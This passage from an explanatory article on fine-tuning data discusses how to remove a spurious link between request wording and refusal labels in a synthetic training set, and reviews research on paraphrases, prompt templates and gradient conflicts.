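|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 82% |
| Keep one rewording per seed | 2,400 | 57% |
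| Keep all, but count each rewording as a quarter of a request | 10,000 | 70% |
| Keep all, but count each rewording as a twentieth | 10,000 | 57% |
| Keep all, but count each synthetic exception nine times | 10,000 | 50% |
| Delete 6,400 synthetic requests that fit the rule | 3,600 | 50% |
| Rewrite half of each cluster in the other form | 10,000 | 50% |

Keeping one rewording per seed cuts the synthetic share from 80% to 17%. The form rule can then lower the average loss by at most about 0.009, compared with 0.22 before. But 90% of the remaining synthetic requests still fit the rule, so the improvement comes entirely from the 2,000 human requests.

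Deletion also shortens training, because one pass through 2,400 requests gives about a quarter as many weight updates as one pass through 10,000. A fair comparison therefore needs about four passes through the smaller set. Deleting too much can also remove facts the model was supposed to learn, as heavy filtering eventually did in the SynthSentry test. A developer who deletes 6,400 requests to reach 50% can at least avoid losing topics by keeping two or three rewordings of each of the 360 seeds that fit the rule and all 20 rewordings of the other 40.

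Down-weighting keeps every request but multiplies the loss on each rewording by a number below 1. With weights between 1/20 and 1, the form rule fits between 57% and 82%. The weight can be chosen from the effective sample size. If gradients within a cluster have a similarity of 0.5, a cluster of 20 carries as much information as 1.9 independent examples, so each rewording should get a weight of 0.095. The form rule then fits 61%. At a similarity of 0.1, the weight rises to about a third and the rule fits 73%. These weights make the best use of the information, but they don't remove the shortcut.

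Counting each exception nine times removes it, but puts half the synthetic weight on 40 seeds. The effective number of meanings in the synthetic part drops from 400 to 144, by the formula for uneven clusters. A model could also still memorise the 40 exceptions.

Giving every cluster ten questions and ten commands takes 4,000 rewrites. Switching 160 whole clusters to the other form would take only 3,200 and would also bring the rule's accuracy to 50%, but each topic would still appear in only one form. With both forms in each cluster, the training set contains the same harmful request as a question and as a command, with the same label, though topics are still repeated.

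### Assigning the new wording at random

The developer should choose the form of each rewording without regard to its label. Flipping a coin for each of the 8,000 rewordings would usually keep the form rule's accuracy on the synthetic requests within about one percentage point of 50%. Flipping only once per seed could leave it five points away.

NVIDIA uses a larger version of this idea to vary the instructions in its own training data. This account comes from NVIDIA, which also makes the generation tool. Nathawani reports in *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity* that the accuracy of early versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models on internal science tests varied by up to 15 percentage points with the phrasing of the question. To reduce this, a program randomly picks values for six properties, including sentence type, tone and the position of the instruction, which gives 3,240 possible combinations.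 A language model then writes a matching instruction, starting from one of 50 seed rows, and model judges check the result.

About 15% to 20% of the generated instructions fail at least one pass-or-fail check. The instructions that pass go before 75% of the existing multiple-choice questions, and the other 25% keep one standard instruction. Nathawani bases that ratio on internal testing, so it is a starting point for other developers.

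Filtering can bring back an imbalance that random assignment had removed. If the checks rejected 20% of the harmful questions in the running example but 5% of everything else, the form rule would fit 52% of the synthetic requests that passed. The gap could be larger if the generating model often declined to reword harmful requests. The developer should count forms and labels again after filtering.

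Rewriting can also create a new cue. Suppose the model turns harmful commands into questions that begin "Could you", while the original harmless questions begin "How do I". Questions and commands would be balanced under both labels, but a question's opening words would reveal its label. Adding examples carries the same risk. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean, contrasting examples can make a model tie a behaviour to a cue it otherwise wouldn't have used. The word-count classifier that found the original pattern should therefore run again on the repaired set.

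### When rewordings should stay

Rewording helps most when a model must learn a fact and use it to answer new questions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each containing six facts such as birthplace and employer. They fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people, then tested them on questions about the other half. With one biography per person, the models reproduced the text almost perfectly but answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, differing in wording and sentence order, they answered 96.6% correctly.

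The order of the facts mattered as much as their wording. Five rewordings with the facts in a fixed order gave 41% accuracy, while the same six sentences in five shuffled orders gave 70%. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to how the models stored the facts. After training on one biography per person, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations just after the person's name identified the employer only about 2% of the time. The model had learned to predict the employer from the preceding sentences, which a question doesn't contain. After training on five varied biographies per person, the classifier was right nearly every time.

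Hundreds of passes through the single biographies didn't have the same effect. But mixing questions about half the people into the training data from the start gave 86.6% without any rewording, so paraphrases aren't the only solution. These results also come from pre-training on very uniform text, while the running example teaches a model which requests to refuse, and its rewordings contain no fact for the model to retrieve later.

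More recent tests find smaller benefits from paraphrases alone. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued the pre-training of OLMo-2 models on 36 recent papers, legal opinions and medical case reports. They compared repeating the originals, adding nine paraphrases of each, and adding new model-written explanations of the same material in the form of a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's multiple-choice accuracy in a test that closely followed the original pre-training settings.

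| Training text | Facts stated in the document | Inferences from the document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and explanations | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Explanations only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases added almost nothing beyond repetition here. In other runs they helped, but only with smaller batches. The explanations helped much more, although the model trained on them alone was worse at completing sentences from the originals. A developer who wants a model to learn a product manual should probably ask for explanations and worked questions as well as rewordings. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a substitute for paraphrases that needs fewer resources: randomly corrupting the input text during training. The paper reports consistent gains over ordinary continued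 pre-training.

Rewordings can also make a model less dependent on the phrasing of its instructions. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) describes a robot-control model with fewer than a billion parameters, trained on data with only 40 instructions. Its developers wrote 20 paraphrases of each, as in the running example, and replaced the original with a random paraphrase 80% of the time. Without the paraphrases, the model scored 12.3 points lower on reworded instructions but the same on six tests unrelated to language. Some paraphrases were commands and others were polite questions, but each kept the action of its original, so the model could not use the form of an instruction to predict the action.

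One paraphrase per request may not be enough. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) added one paraphrase for each of 10,000 requests in a general instruction set, as a baseline for another method. They tested the models on 100 requests, each with ten paraphrases, and measured how often a judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's. For Llama-3-8b, the win rate on the worst paraphrase rose only from 1.44% to 1.77%, and the average fell from 15.39% to 13.75%. With 100 requests, changes this small could be noise.

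### Four ways of arranging templates in training

A developer who has several wordings of each example must also decide how to arrange them in training. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared four arrangements in their tests on unfamiliar kinds of task. They used two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama3.2-1B, and two larger ones, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B, none previously instruction-tuned. A batch is a group of examples that the program processes together.

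- **Single:** each dataset has one template.
- **All shuffled:** every example appears in every template, in random order.
- **All in one batch:** every version of an example appears in the same batch.
- **One at a time:** each batch uses one template, and the same examples return in the other templates in later batches.

They also tested two methods that add a second term to the loss. PPCL, a consistency method, penalises a model for giving different output probabilities to different wordings of an example. CoIN, a contrastive method, makes the model's internal representations more similar for wordings of the same example and less similar for different examples. The table gives the ROUGE-L score with the worst template.

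| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.308 | 0.210 | 0.416 | 0.519 |
| All shuffled | 0.406 | 0.310 | 0.485 | 0.458 |
| All in one batch | 0.452 | 0.379 | 0.467 | 0.464 |
| One at a time | 0.449 | 0.363 | 0.462 | 0.493 |
| PPCL | 0.368 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.392 | 0.302 | 0.480 | 0.530 |

Varied templates helped three of the four models, especially the small ones. With one template at a time, Llama3.2-1B's worst score rose from 0.210 to 0.363. Longer training explains little of this gain, because five passes with a single template, which roughly matched the number of updates, reached only 0.242.

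Llama3.1-8B was the exception. All three multi-template arrangements lowered its worst score and barely changed its average. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that the model had little room to improve because it already did well with one template, and that it learned most of what it could in the first 1,000 steps.

The extra loss terms added little over simpler methods. CoIN had the best average on Qwen3-8B and the best worst-template score on Llama3.1-8B, but on the small models both CoIN and PPCL did worse than training on one template at a time. CoIN strongly aligned the representations at the end of the answer, where its loss applied, but the effect was much weaker at the end of the prompt, where the model starts to write. PPCL made Llama3.2-1B's outputs more consistent on the kinds of task it had trained on, but on new tasks they were less consistent than with any other multi-template method.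 The researchers didn't tune CoIN's settings, so better ones might narrow the difference.

No method came close to removing the sensitivity. The gap between the best and worst templates ranged from 57% with single templates to 40% with all templates in one batch. Most of the tests had short answers or fixed options, so the gap could differ for an assistant that writes long replies.

### Conflicting gradients

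Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute the differences between arrangements to conflicts between the gradients of different templates. Suppose one wording of an example would raise a weight by 3 units and another would lower it by 1. A batch containing both would raise it by their average, 1, so part of what the model could learn from each wording cancels out.

The researchers measured this in the two Llama models while training with all templates in one batch. At least two templates pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the trainable weights in the smaller model and 64% in the larger one. Averaging the gradients reduced their size by 18% to 20%. The conflict was strongest in the earliest layers, which depend most on the wording of the prompt.

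These shares are less alarming than they look, because a weight counts as conflicting even if only one template's gradient has the opposite sign from the rest. If the signs for five templates were random, 94% of the weights would conflict. The gradients' average cosine similarity was 0.54, so much of the change was shared across templates.

The scores also only partly support the explanation. The conflict should do the most harm when all templates share a batch, yet in three of the four models this setup had a slightly higher worst score than training on one template at a time. It did worse on the average and best scores of the small models. Separate batches also don't remove the conflict, because one template's update can still partly undo another's.

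Sadrieh tested the idea more directly by changing how the gradients combine. One method, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest values from each template's gradient. For each weight, it then checks whether the positive or negative values have the larger total, and averages only the values with that sign. This method and a similar one nearly halved the variance between wordings of the same example in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. This is better evidence that the conflict matters. However, the method needs memory for a separate gradient from each template.

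### Varying prompts for a known task

Gains can be larger when the model will only be used for the tasks it was trained on. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) had ten language models write prompts for each of several reasoning and reading tasks. They used 400 of the prompts to fine-tune LLaMA3-8B, switching to a new random prompt every few steps, and kept 50 for testing.

With the method's default settings, accuracy on the 50 test prompts averaged 87.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points between prompts. Training with one human-written prompt gave 81.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. About ten good prompts usually gave most of the benefit, and changing the prompt every eight steps instead of every step made little difference.

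The test prompts came from the same ten models as the training prompts, so their phrasing was probably similar in many ways. The result is good evidence of robustness to similar prompts, but Sadrieh and Štefánik's smaller gains are a better guide to what to expect on unfamiliar tasks.

### Choosing a single training prompt

Developers can keep one instruction for a whole task without necessarily making the model more sensitive to wording, as Jaekeol Choi's experiment showed, but their choice of instruction can affect what the model forgets. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training Prompt Matters*, trained models on one task and then on a second, using either the original prompt for the second task or one of 20 paraphrases. The choice hardly affected performance on the second task. In one sequence, however, Llama-2-7b-chat's score on the first task ranged from 65% below the original prompt's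 result to 91% above it, depending on the paraphrase. Prompts that reduced forgetting also tended to improve performance on tasks the model had never seen.

The best predictor of a good prompt was a low loss before training. Shi and colleagues therefore propose writing 20 paraphrases, measuring the model's loss with each on a sample of the data, and training with the one with the lowest loss. Across four models and several training methods, this raised average performance by 0.2 to 4.9 points. Choosing the highest-loss prompt lowered average performance in every comparison they report. A plausible reason is that a prompt the model already handles well requires smaller changes to its weights, which interfere less with other tasks.

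They tested each new task with the same prompt used in training, so the gains don't show that the model handles rewording better. A developer worried about the model losing skills could use this method to pick a single prompt, but a developer whose users will word their requests differently has more reason to train on many prompts.

### An order for the decisions

The order of repairs affects both their cost and their result. Deleting near-duplicates before checking labels can remove useful contrasts, and thinning clusters before rewriting them leaves fewer wordings to balance. For a set like the running example, a developer could proceed as follows:

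1. **Check the labels.** Correct wrong ones and delete accidental exact copies. Keep pairs in which a small change of wording changes the right answer, such as "my home router" and "my neighbour's router".
2. **Decide what the rewordings are for.** If the set has to teach facts, keep them, vary the order of the facts and add new explanations. If it has to teach a judgement, such as when to refuse, new seeds are usually worth more than further rewordings.
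3. **Look for a link between wording and label.** If there is none, leave the wording alone. If there is one, decide whether it is a legitimate cue before trying to break it.
4. **Break an unwanted link within each cluster.** Assign forms at random under both labels, check that each rewrite keeps its meaning, and run the word-count classifier again.
5. **Reduce the repetition.** Drawing one random rewording per cluster for each pass keeps all the wordings available. After the rewriting step, each pass through the running example would contain 2,400 requests, and the form rule would fit about half of them. Four passes would repeat each human request exactly, so private details should come out first.
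6. **Compare models before and after the repair.** Give both the same number of weight updates, and test them on harmless commands and harmful questions from a source that played no part in the repair. If the repaired model does no better on these, look for another cause before editing the set further.
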